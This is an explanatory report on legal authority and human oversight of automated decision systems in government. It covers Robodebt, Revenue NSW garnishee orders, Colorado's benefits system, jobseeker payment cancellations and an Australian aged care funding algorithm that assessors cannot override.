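# Human authority over AI in government decisions on benefits, licences and enforcement

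## Why government decisions need their own kind of assurance

Governments in many countries use software to decide, or to help officials decide, who gets a benefit, who keeps a licence, and whom to investigate or fine. Much of this software simply applies a formula from a statute to the figures on a form. Other systems use machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from past data, to predict, for example, the likelihood of fraud. The term automated decision system covers both kinds, whether the software makes the official decision or only supplies a score, a flag or a recommendation.

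Automated decision-making is widespread in government. For *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, Australia's information regulator, the OAIC, reviewed the websites of 23 federal agencies that have statutory permission to automate decisions. In *Automated decision-making*, an Australian Senate committee cited findings from 2024 that every portfolio of the New South Wales government used automated decision-making systems.

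AI assurance is the work of gathering and checking evidence that an AI system and the organisation around it meet stated requirements. The *Glossary of Terms* from the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, defines assurance by its result, "justified confidence" that a system works as claimed and in a trustworthy way in its setting. It defines an audit as an evaluation of performance or process against transparent criteria. The developer, the organisation that uses the system or an outside firm can carry out assurance. The UK Government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* gives outside firms a particularly important role because they can verify independently.

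None of these definitions specifies the requirements. A tool that sorts holiday photographs may need to be little more than accurate and reliable. But refusing someone a benefit is an exercise of legal power, and the law sets conditions on who may exercise that power and how.

### One claim and six points

Suppose a statute requires the Secretary of a housing department to pay a rent supplement to any tenant whose income last month was below $2,000. It also allows the Secretary to pay the supplement to a tenant above the limit who would otherwise suffer serious hardship. Ana, a cleaner, applies online and mentions in a comment box that her landlord has threatened to evict her, but the department's system does not process comments. Her employer has just paid her three months of overdue wages in one sum. The system gets that figure from the tax office, treats it as one month's income, finds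 her over the limit and drafts a refusal letter.

There are six points at which a human may act.

1. Supplying facts. Ana enters her rent and hours. A clerk may add documents or correct the payroll figure.
2. Seeing a recommendation. A caseworker opens the file and finds "refuse" on the screen, with or without the figures behind it.
3. Deciding. Someone with the legal power to grant or refuse the claim does so, or the software does it and nobody stands at this point.
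4. Overriding. Before the refusal takes effect, an official replaces the system's result with a different one.
5. Reviewing. Ana asks the department to look again, and another official reconsiders the refusal. Lawyers call this internal review.
6. Hearing an appeal. A tribunal or court takes up the case. A tribunal can often decide the claim afresh (merits review), while a court on judicial review normally asks only whether the department acted lawfully.

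A caseworker can override a system that only recommends by deciding the other way, but if the system makes the decision, someone has to notice the case and stop the decision letter, which is much harder. An override can also complicate later review. The *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal bills, asks officials who commission legislation to consider whether a person can seek merits review of a decision that a human has substituted for the system's.

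Agencies can use software at several of these points. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, lists five roles for it: making the decision, recommending one, showing the official the relevant law and policy, producing a summary or preliminary assessment, and automating part of the fact-finding. In Ana's case the damage came from automated fact-finding, which sounds like the most modest of the five. A caseworker who trusts the payroll figure will pass the error on in good faith.

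Agencies differ in which points they staff. Danielle Citron, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, sorted American systems along these lines in *Technological Due Process* (2008), the early statement of the whole problem. Some state systems for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid for only the usual ten treatments when a doctor billed for twelve, without checking whether exceptional circumstances justified the other two. A person reviewed the case only if the doctor complained, so human involvement began at the fifth point. In Florida, by contrast, caseworkers interviewed claimants to judge whether they suffered a "hardship" and entered the answer themselves.

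In 2005, Florida's online benefits form had no menu option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, although state law allowed such claims. Caseworkers could not overrule the omission, because the form was the only way to apply. The form's design therefore shut these relatives out before their claims could reach any of the six points.

### Who holds the power

The statute in the example gives the power to the Secretary, who cannot read every claim. The Secretary therefore signs a delegation allowing officials of a certain rank to exercise the power. The legal decision-maker is the person or office that holds the power under the statute or a valid delegation. A clerk outside the delegation cannot lawfully refuse Ana's claim, even if the clerk's judgement is sound.

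The NSW Ombudsman, the state watchdog for maladministration, concluded in *The new machinery of government* (2021) that an agency cannot give or delegate a statutory function to a machine, though a machine may assist the person who holds it. A parliament can change this by authorising automation in the statute. Even then, the Commonwealth Ombudsman advises that the provision should name a position, such as the department's Secretary, with ultimate responsibility for the decision. Under the usual drafting described by the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, whoever arranges for the system's use must also take reasonable steps to ensure that it makes only decisions a natural person could validly make.

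How much a machine can properly do depends on the kind of decision. The income test in Ana's case is rule-bound because the law fixes the answer once the facts are known. The hardship clause confers discretion, which is room to weigh circumstances and choose among lawful outcomes. Certain statutory phrases usually mark discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's examples are that the decision-maker "may" do something, must judge whether a person is "fit and proper", or must be satisfied of something before acting. Such phrases are difficult to code because the decision-maker must settle the weight of each factor in the particular case. An agency that fixes the weights in advance risks what lawyers call fettering, which means binding itself to an answer before it has considered the person. Australian courts have not yet settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally, and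 the Ombudsman recommends getting independent legal advice before automating any discretion.

One claim can contain both kinds of decision. If the department codes the income limit but leaves out the hardship clause, Ana's refusal could be unlawful even if the payroll figure is right, because nobody considered the eviction threat.

Two further duties apply throughout the process. The right to be heard means a person can put her case to an unbiased decision-maker. The duty to give reasons means the agency must explain the result, at least where it seriously affects someone. These duties depend on each other, since Ana cannot contest the payroll figure unless the letter shows it. The NSW Ombudsman asks for reasons that are accurate, meaningful and understandable, and says agencies should tell people when a machine made or contributed to the decision.

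In *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* (2026), Martina Conticelli, an administrative lawyer in Rome, examines a hypothetical case modelled on a real Dutch episode. A restaurant owner applies for a pandemic bonus on a government platform, and a page tells her that she is ineligible. She cannot amend or resubmit the form, nobody hears her side, and the page gives no reasons. When she asks the office, staff tell her that the page was a formal denial. She never learns whether her own mistake caused it. Lawyers then have to ask whether a web page is a "decision" at all. The NSW Ombudsman notes that Australia's Federal Court has suggested that a decision requires somebody to have reached a conclusion by a mental process. If so, a person refused by a machine may have no decision to challenge in court.

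### An accurate order that broke the law

The case of Revenue NSW, the debt collector for the state of New South Wales, illustrates why accuracy is not enough. The state's fines legislation lets the head of the agency issue garnishee orders, which require a third party such as a bank to hand over money it holds for a debtor. From 2016 an automated system issued large numbers of these orders every day. Unaware of the system, people complained to the NSW Ombudsman that the agency had taken everything in their accounts and left them unable to pay rent or buy groceries.

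These people had failed to pay fines they owed. The system might well have passed a test of whether it had found the right person and the right debt. But senior counsel advised the Ombudsman that the orders were unlawful. The statute requires the decision-maker to be satisfied of certain things before issuing an order, and counsel found that no official with the power to do so had thought about them, according to iTnews' *Revenue NSW unlawfully collected debts using automated system*. The agency added a manual step in March 2019, but counsel thought this was also insufficient. According to IDM's *NSW Automated Debt Recovery System Failed Legal Standards*, a later report found that the system had operated contrary to law from January 2016 to March 2019, while legal advice confirmed that the version in place since May 2022 complies.

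The agency could have found this out earlier. The Ombudsman had formally suggested that it take legal advice on the system, but eleven months later it had not done so because it believed its changes had dealt with any legal problem. Someone checking only the software would have had no reason to raise the legal question. Government decisions need their own kind of assurance mainly because the checks must include whether a particular office-holder exercised a particular power and considered what the statute requires.

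The case also shows what the state can do to people who have no alternative. Ana cannot take her claim to another housing department, just as a debtor cannot choose which office collects a fine. Citron describes a federal system that matched names across databases to find parents who owed child support. It wrongly identified one man as owing $206,000, and he and his lawyer needed more than two months to convince the California district attorney's office of the mistake. People who never received notice of such a claim could lose part of their wages and their driving or professional licences by default. An airline pilot affected by the aviation watch list testified that officials had detained him about eighty times in one year.

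### Programmers as rule-makers

Citron's larger argument starts from a division in American administrative law. When an agency acts against one person on that person's own facts, the person gets notice and a chance to be heard. When it makes a rule for everybody, individual hearings would be impracticable, so the public gets to comment on a draft. She argued that an agency that automates does both jobs at once, and the people affected get neither protection. A programmer has to interpret a statute to turn it into code. That interpretation then governs every claim, although nobody published it for comment and no legislature gave the programmer power to make rules.

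She shows how a rule can change when programmers turn it into code. Federal law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps (help with buying groceries), with six exceptions that refer to further exceptions, which in turn refer to others. A programmer may be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

Her main evidence is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004 after a twenty-day pilot in a few counties. She reports from the state's release notes that programmers had put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into it by April 2007. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that no law authorised, and the state took about two years to correct it. Others gave food stamps to students who did not work the required twenty hours a week. The system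 produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. Colorado's food stamp error rate rose from about 2.9 per cent before the launch to 7.4 per cent in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5 per cent. While a careless caseworker harms the people on one caseload, a wrong rule in code affects every claim it applies to until someone finds it. This is also how Australia's Robodebt scheme came to issue so many unlawful welfare debts.

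It can be very hard to tell from a single case that a rule is wrong. Citron imagines a sixty-year-old Colorado woman who loses her flat, spends two weeks with her sister and then lives on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless despite the stay with her sister, because it lasted under ninety days, and this can entitle her to more food stamps. The caseworker enters the facts and answers an on-screen question about whether the woman is a "beggar", which no federal or state policy asks. The system classifies her as not homeless, and the worker adopts the result. The worker may have misrecorded the stay, a programmer may have wrongly excluded people who stay with relatives, or the invented question may have caused the error. The first error calls for a hearing and the others for a challenge to the rule, but the woman cannot tell which she needs because the system kept no audit trail of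 the facts and rules it applied.

Citron calls Colorado a worst case, so the numbers are a poor guide to what is typical. She responds that milder failures would be more dangerous in one respect, because nobody would notice them. This is plausible but hard to test.

She also makes the bolder claim that there is little meaningful difference between a fully automated system and one in which a caseworker has the last word. She attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Caseworkers in Colorado, California and Texas reviewed and finalised the computers' results, yet vast numbers of errors still went through. But her own material suggests a second explanation. Colorado's staff entered fictitious data to get round known errors, and officials issued 5,943 pages of instructions for such workarounds. At least some of those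 workers knew the machine was wrong but had no proper way to override it, and training them to be more sceptical would not have given them one.

Citron's remedies would produce much of the evidence that an assurer needs. She recommends that agencies keep audit trails showing every rule applied in a case and who recorded each fact, that officers who hear appeals explain in detail any reliance on a computer's findings, and that vendors publish the source code. Almost two decades later, Angela Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (2026) compares legal systems and finds that traceability and human oversight are emerging as standards in their own right. Ferrari Zumbini also generalises Citron's point about programmers, arguing that agencies increasingly exercise discretion when they design the algorithm rather than when a case arrives.

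### Banks, insurers and slow officials

One objection is that none of this is unique to government. Private firms also automate decisions, and a refused mortgage or a cancelled health policy can do more harm than a parking fine. Australia's financial regulator told the Senate committee that lenders' AI scoring may draw on social media activity and mobile phone use, and that opaque systems make a refusal difficult to challenge. The freedom to go elsewhere also helps less if most lenders rely on similar scores.

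The objection is right about the gravity of the harm. Many government decisions are trivial, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman asks for closer scrutiny where a decision could seriously harm someone than where its effects are brief and easy to reverse. But the objection does not address authority. A bank lends its own money and, within credit and discrimination law, chooses its own criteria, so it can hand the choice to a machine. The Secretary in Ana's case has only the power that the statute confers, on the statute's terms. Secrecy is harder to defend in government for a similar reason. The New South Wales Council for Civil Liberties accepted before the committee that companies have an interest in keeping their models private, but argued for higher standards of transparency from agencies. Private law may well need stricter rules for lenders and insurers, but they would differ from the rules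 for government.

The other objection, more uncomfortable for defenders of human decision-making, is that officials are slow and inconsistent, and some are prejudiced. Citron notes that the backlog at the US commission that handles job discrimination complaints grew from 6,133 charges in 1966 to 130,000 in 1977, long before the automated systems she criticises. Frontline staff also make up policy when the official policy is vague or contradicts itself. Automation can also get help to people who would never have applied. American schools enrol children for free lunches by matching pupils' names against benefit records, with no form to fill in. Conticelli reports that Italy's administrative courts treat the efficiency of algorithms as consistent with the constitutional principle of sound administration.

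The evidence on bias is mixed. Professor Anton van den Hengel told the Senate committee that anyone who asks a machine about its bias will get "the true answer", which nobody could say of an official. An agency can run ten thousand test claims through a program and compare the results by sex or postcode. A research centre on automated decision-making replied that attempts to control bias at the output level have not yet proved effective, and that even the largest technology companies struggle with it. Both can be right, because measuring bias is easier than removing it. Someone still has to run the tests, however, and agencies often have not. By Citron's account, Colorado's contractor never tested the system for mistakes in the policy it contained.

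Citron concedes that automation is preferable where consistency matters more than discretion, where human prejudice is a greater danger than automation bias, and where the decision requires no judgement about the particular situation. She would keep humans for policies that let people plead extenuating circumstances. In Ana's case, software would then apply the income test and an official would apply the hardship clause.

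Letting software approve benefits while only humans can refuse them is risky, because wrongful payments can do harm. Colorado ended up owing the federal government more than $10 million for food stamps it should not have issued, and its system sent out 11,000 overpayment notices that did not tell recipients what to do. A family paid by mistake can find itself in debt a year later, after it has spent the money. Paying quickly still helps someone in Ana's position, and an agency can do it for the clear cases if it checks the coded rules before launch and leaves an official with the authority to depart from them and a working button for doing so.

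## Robodebt and cancelled jobseeker payments in Australia

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. Software compared tax records with the income people had reported, calculated a debt and demanded repayment, normally without an official looking at the file. A second failure, which came to light in 2024, affected far fewer people and is harder to spot. Software kept cancelling jobseekers' payments automatically after Parliament had given officials a choice about whether to cancel.

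### How averaging produced a debt

Centrelink, the arm of the Department of Human Services that paid benefits, calculated them fortnight by fortnight. People reported their earnings for each fortnight, and their benefit fell as those earnings rose above a certain level. The tax office had only the totals that employers reported, and employers did not have to say when in the financial year the work was done.

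The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, described the process in an overview reprinted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). When the employer's total differed from the income a person had declared, the system directed the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had given. Where the average exceeded what the person could earn without losing benefit, the system treated the person as overpaid and raised a debt, often with a 10 per cent penalty. Centrelink deducted repayments from current benefits. It pursued former recipients through debt collectors and could take their tax refunds.

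Suppose Tom earns A$2,000 a fortnight in a warehouse for 13 fortnights. The job ends, and he spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on a benefit, truthfully reporting no income. His employer reports A$26,000 for the financial year. The system averages this over 26 fortnights and counts A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight Tom was on the benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight (the real rules are more complicated), the system calculates that Centrelink overpaid him A$400 each fortnight. Tom owes nothing, but he is charged a debt of A$5,200 for the 13 fortnights, plus the penalty of A$520.

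If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, the average would have been right, but only because Tom's pay was steady. The policy researcher Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, explained on the website Austaxpolicy that averaging effectively assumed stable earnings all year. This assumption is poor for casual workers, and especially for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

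Tom could also incur the debt by answering honestly. The letter asked people to confirm their total income and their employer's name. Many did, because both were correct and nobody had warned them that the system would then spread the income evenly over the whole period. By late January 2017, the online system had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had dealt with.

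### The checks that officers used to make

Centrelink had matched its records against tax data for years before Robodebt. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), by Richard Glenn, then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, reports that matching under the older process found about 300,000 discrepancies a year and that staff investigated the roughly 20,000 with the highest risk. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Administrative law and Centrelink's "robodebt" system* (2017), an officer read the person's file and asked for an explanation. If that did not settle the matter, the officer obtained detailed pay records, often directly from the employer, and entered them into a calculator program to work out the debt. Income had to be counted in the benefit fortnight in which the person had earned it.

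Robodebt removed nearly all of this. The department stopped picking out the strongest cases because it now meant to pursue every discrepancy, and it planned about 783,000 interventions for 2016–17. It stopped using its legal power to demand records from employers and left people to find payslips up to five years old, although its own website had advised keeping them for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In the department's 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact at all, so it could have predicted that the software would average most people's income by default.

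AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that the online phase had "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts". The person accused had to supply the facts, and an official with authority over the case might first see it when that person complained. This was deliberate. The government expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and those savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

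### Why the debts had no legal basis

The Social Security Act 1991 based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. An average cannot prove that figure unless other evidence shows that the pay was steady over exactly the period averaged. The Solicitor-General gave the government this advice in September 2019. In November the Federal Court declared in *Amato* that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. So even an official who had read Tom's file and conscientiously applied the average would have had no power to raise the debt.

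The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. The department needed evidence of a debt before it could demand repayment, but it treated silence as evidence. Terry Carney, a law professor and former member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, calls the decisions legally "irrational" in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) because no evidence capable of proving a debt supported them. The penalty required a finding that the person had broken the law by failing to report a change in income, but the Commission saw no sign that anybody had considered this.

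Officials had warnings from the beginning. In late 2014 in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 noted that the law would have to change. Yet the proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards stated that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that Centrelink would assess income in the same way as before.

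Later warnings did not stop the averaging either. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside a number of debts because an average alone did not prove that a person owed money. The department corrected those people's cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt had little chance of learning about them. In August 2018 a law firm sent the Department of Social Services a draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but that department neither acted on the advice nor had it finalised.

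The Ombudsman's office also reviewed the scheme and accepted it. Glenn was satisfied that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available" to the department at the time of the decision. He reasoned that administrators must work with the best information they have and can decide again if more arrives. He also noted that about 20 per cent of people who made contact turned out to owe nothing, much the same as under the manual process. This comparison is weak support for the online system because the manual figure came from high-risk files in which officers could chase payslips, so it is little evidence about people who never received the letter.

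More seriously, a debt can be "accurate" on the available information and still have no legal basis. According to the Commission's overview, the Department of Social Services gave Glenn's office an untrue explanation of its 2014 advice, and Glenn then decided not to question in his report whether averaging was legally authorised. Ministers then relied on the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

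### Refunds, settlements and the Royal Commission

Carney counts 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. In 2020 the government promised to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, and the refunds and cancelled debts totalled A$1.751 billion.

Compensation took much longer. The government settled a class action in November 2020, on the day set for trial. According to Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the court approved the deal in June 2021, and the government also consented to declarations that some of its decisions were not validly made. The claimants appealed in 2024, after the Royal Commission had uncovered new evidence. *New robodebt class action settlement*, published by Services Australia, the successor to the Department of Human Services, reports that on 23 June 2026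 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, plus A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for running the settlement.

SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. People who chose a fixed sum should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who asked for an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, nearly twelve years after the full online system began sending letters.

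The Commission's July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The inquiry linked at least three known suicides to the scheme, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), Holmes found dishonesty and collusion to keep the scheme's lack of legal foundation from coming to light, and that the bodies that should have checked the scheme, including the Ombudsman and the tribunal, had presented no real obstacle.

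Two recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) deal directly with automation. Recommendation 17.1 is that the Commonwealth should consider legislating for "a consistent legal framework in which automation in government services can operate". Under the same recommendation, people affected by automated decisions should have a clear path to review, and departments should explain on their websites, in plain language, that they automate decisions and how the process works. Departments should also make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Recommendation 17.2 is that the Commonwealth should consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor automated decision-making and audit its technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use.

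The wording is cautious, since in both cases the government need only "consider" the reform. It is also odd that 17.2 omits lawfulness from the things to audit, when Robodebt's central defect was that it was unlawful. The Commission addressed lawfulness in other recommendations, for instance that new budget proposals state whether they need a change in the law, and that departments either finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why not.

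The government accepted the recommendations at least in principle. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that it undertook to consider both the framework and the auditing body, and work on a federal framework followed. Carney thinks the reforms since Robodebt restore an adequate route for an individual with a grievance but do little to prevent a faulty system from harming many people at once. The unpublished tribunal decisions support his view, because individual appeals succeeded for years while the scheme continued.

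### When "must" became "may"

Two months after the Commission reported, outside lawyers advising the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) on another matter noticed a possible problem, dating from April 2022, with its jobseeker penalties. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes what happened.

Many Australian jobseekers must attend appointments, apply for jobs and complete other tasks in return for their payments. The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalises people who repeatedly fail to do so. People get demerit points for missed tasks, and those with enough points can enter a "penalty zone". There, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment and the second costs two. After the third, the person loses the payment and has to wait four weeks and reapply. The Department of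 Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the computer system, while officials at Services Australia decide whether an excuse is reasonable.

Until April 2022, under section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act, the Secretary of the department "must" cancel a jobseeker's payment if the person had persistently failed to meet the requirements and had no reasonable excuse for the latest failure. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response to that person's failure. The government's explanatory material gave the example of a jobseeker who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day. Cancelling the payment could be pointless even if the person had no good excuse.

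The software did not change, so it still cancelled a payment as soon as an official rejected the jobseeker's excuse and recorded the failure. It had no step at which the official could decide against cancellation, and the Ombudsman found that officials were not considering for themselves whether to cancel. Between April 2022 and July 2024, 964 people lost their payments this way.

An official therefore took part in every one of these cases, and an auditor checking for human involvement would have found it. But the official judged only the jobseeker's excuse, and the software treated that judgement as if it also settled whether to cancel the payment.

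The Act also contains a deeming provision, section 6A, which lets the Secretary arrange for computer programs to make social security decisions and treats the results as the Secretary's own. The Secretary was therefore legally the decision-maker for each cancellation. The Ombudsman nonetheless found the cancellations unlawful, because attributing a decision to the Secretary does not mean that anyone exercised the discretion.

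### How two agencies missed it

DEWR itself had asked for the amendment. Its policy staff wanted the statute to fit existing practice better and did not expect any process to change. They assumed the department's lawyers understood how much of the process was automatic, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the effect of the new wording. The lawyers told the Ombudsman that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

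Services Australia came close to catching the mistake. In April 2021 its staff asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and described a meeting as "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill would support current processes, not change them, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. It could not show the Ombudsman any record of how it had reached that view.

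Both agencies had quality checks, but nobody inside either agency found the missing discretion in the 17 months before the outside lawyers mentioned it. DEWR tested new releases of the software against its business rules, the department's own statement of what the software should do. If those rules left out a legal requirement, the software could still pass every test. Services Australia checked whether decisions had support in legislation, but it too believed that automatic cancellation was lawful. DEWR's staff did find ordinary programming faults, including two that kept people in the penalty zone too long and affected 1,165 jobseekers. Later analysis found more faults.

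DEWR then took almost six weeks to seek formal advice. It received a draft in March 2024 but did not pause these cancellations until 4 July. It did not announce the pause, and it did not brief the Ombudsman's office until late November. The Ombudsman accepted that the right course in September 2023 was unclear. But once the draft advice arrived, the department had enough to act on, and by waiting it left jobseekers to bear the risk. Another 45 people automatically lost their payments under a related rule after the Secretary had paused cancellations under that rule too.

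As a safeguard, the same 2022 Act required DEWR's Secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework covering natural justice, human rights, transparency, privacy and accessibility. More than three years later, the framework did not exist. The Secretary had delayed it after the Robodebt Royal Commission so that it would match the wider work on automated decisions that the government was doing in response to the Commission. The Ombudsman said the Secretary could have made the framework and revised it later.

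The agencies accepted the recommendations addressed to them. DEWR began reviewing each cancellation and working with Services Australia to contact the people affected and arrange compensation. It also paused several other penalties and commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to examine the computer system. In June 2025 Deloitte concluded that it could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions.

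In October 2026 the department announced that some of the paused powers would return on the 26th. Welfare groups objected in the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) that important questions remained unanswered. They noted that the department had cancelled more than 80,000 payments under the returning rules in one year before the pause. Nearly all of those must have fallen outside the group of 964, which built up over more than two years.

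### A wrong calculation and a choice nobody made

Robodebt calculated debts incorrectly. Anyone with Tom's payslips can work out what he owed, and a handful of test cases with irregular earnings would have exposed the fault before launch. No such test exists for the jobseeker cancellations, because an official who weighed the circumstances might lawfully have cancelled any one of the 964 payments. Someone had to compare the statute with a diagram of the process and ask who was making the choice that the word "may" had created.

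Adding a human also affects the two faults differently. From July 2015, before the online system was ready, Centrelink staff applied the Robodebt approach by hand to about 100,000 discrepancies. Where they relied on averages alone, those debts had no better legal basis than the later ones. Only an official with the authority to reject the averaging rule, or to demand real pay records, could have helped. For the jobseekers, an official who considered whether cancellation was appropriate would have supplied the missing step, but would also have needed a way to act on the answer, which the software did not provide. Assessors using an Australian aged care tool had a similar problem, because they could not override its result.

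The manual stage is also relevant to a dispute about how far the technology was to blame. Paul Henman, whose work Carney surveys, argues that Robodebt was not a technological failure and that an "overly responsive" public service was at fault. This argument has considerable force, since senior officials went ahead despite legal warnings. But although officials chose the unlawful rule, automation let them apply it to half a million people. Staff had previously managed about 20,000 investigations a year, while the online system was sending out 20,000 notices a week in late 2016.

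The two systems' faults partly overlap. Robodebt applied a penalty automatically, without anyone judging whether the person had failed to report income and whether they had a reasonable excuse. The jobseeker system also made plain errors.

Parliament could have kept the automatic cancellations lawful by not amending the statute. On 7 April 2022 the software did what section 42AF(2) required, at least on this point. The law changed the next day, and the same code then produced unlawful cancellations. To legalise Robodebt's averaging, by contrast, Parliament would have had to change the basis of people's entitlements years after they were paid.

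Redress is harder when nobody made the original decision. The government could reduce Tom's debt to zero and return what he had paid. But for a jobseeker whose payment stopped in 2022, DEWR has to consider what an official would have decided at the time. The file may contain little about the person's circumstances because the process never collected that information.

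## The Australian aged care tool that assessors could not override

Since a new Aged Care Act took effect on 1 November 2025, Australian law has required officials deciding home care funding to accept an algorithm's result, even if the person who interviewed the applicant thinks it is wrong. The algorithm is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire that assessors complete when an older person asks for government-funded help at home. In the jobseeker cancellations, by contrast, Parliament had given officials a choice, but the software did not let them exercise it.

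### From the interview to a funding level

The programme, Support at Home, has eight funding levels. They run from A$10,731 a year at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. Neighbouring levels differ by about A$5,300 to A$20,000, so a person placed one level too low can miss out on a good deal of care.

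Assessors work for organisations under contract to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* puts the contracts at A$1.5 billion over five years. An interview can take up to three hours if the person's needs are complex, and assessors conduct about 24 per cent of assessments by telephone, officials told a Senate inquiry in about April 2026 (The Medical Republic, *What are human assessors good for*). The assessor enters the answers and, where relevant, uses one or more of 11 clinically validated instruments, such as a depression scale or a mobility test. The algorithm ignores notes in the free-text boxes, but the assessor later uses them to write a support plan, which has to fit the funding level.

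One algorithm sets that level. According to internal papers that the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law, it has three layers, which take account of what the person can do, then how well existing help meets their needs, and finally "compounding factors", which make one person's care more complex than that of someone otherwise similar. The result is a Support at Home level, a place in a separate programme for people with lower needs, or a finding that the person is ineligible for ongoing help.

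A second algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how long they wait for funding and can matter as much as the level. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one family's complaint to the Commonwealth Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs. On 30 June 2026 more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

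The Audit Office calls the funding algorithm "rules-based", and the same answers should always produce the same level. But the third layer consists of regression equations, which are formulas whose weights come from statistical analysis of data. In October 2025 an official noted in an internal email that the Aged Care Rules, the regulations under the Act, set out the first two layers but not these equations. A lawyer therefore could not calculate a client's level from the Rules alone.

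### A decision-maker who must accept the result

Formally, a person known as an assessment delegate approves access to services under section 65 of the Act and decides the funding level under section 78. But a section 78 decision must follow the criteria in the Rules. According to the department's talking points, section 81-10 of the Rules does not allow a delegate to approve an ongoing level different from the tool's.

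Staff received clear instructions on overrides very late. On 14 October 2025, less than three weeks before the Act commenced, officials were still settling their "dot points on override". A new edition of the assessment manual, published on 31 October, limited overrides to recommendations for residential care or for short-term help such as restorative, transition or end-of-life care. Assessors were not allowed to move anyone between levels, such as from level 3 to level 4.

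The override function stayed in the software, however, and prompted assessors for a reason whenever they used it. The department planned to monitor its use and raise breaches of the guidance with the contractors. An auditor looking only at the screen would have seen what good practice usually recommends, because only the manual showed that assessors could not use the function to change the amount of ongoing help.

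The department had prepared answers for assessors who objected. It said they could not override the result for First Nations people, but should consider using culturally appropriate instruments within the tool. Another answer dealt with disagreement over the outcome by the client, the assessor or the delegate. It said the client could ask for reconsideration within 28 days, but gave no recourse for the assessor or the delegate. A delegate who found an error in the assessment could, however, request a correction within 42 days.

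At the Senate hearing, David Pocock, an independent senator, asked what the delegates were for if they were the decision-makers but could not change anything. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary in the department, replied that they checked that assessors had filled in the tool as trained. She added that "the outcome of the algorithm is not the decision taken by the assessor". By her account, the assessor decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers accurately represent the person.

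That is probably a fair description of the job. It means that human authority covers only the facts, because the law requires the funding level to be decided by rule. The Ombudsman also concluded that assessors have no legal authority to replace the tool's decisions. So, unlike in the jobseeker case, a delegate who signs off a result she thinks is too low is doing what the law requires. The dispute is about whether the formula is good enough to bind everyone.

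### How the override disappeared

Assessors could override the tool while the department was trying it out. Prototyping began in 2020. In 2022 assessors used the tool on actors playing older people, in a small trial that Flinders University oversaw. A three-month national trial began in April 2023. Officials told the Senate inquiry that the government decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override.

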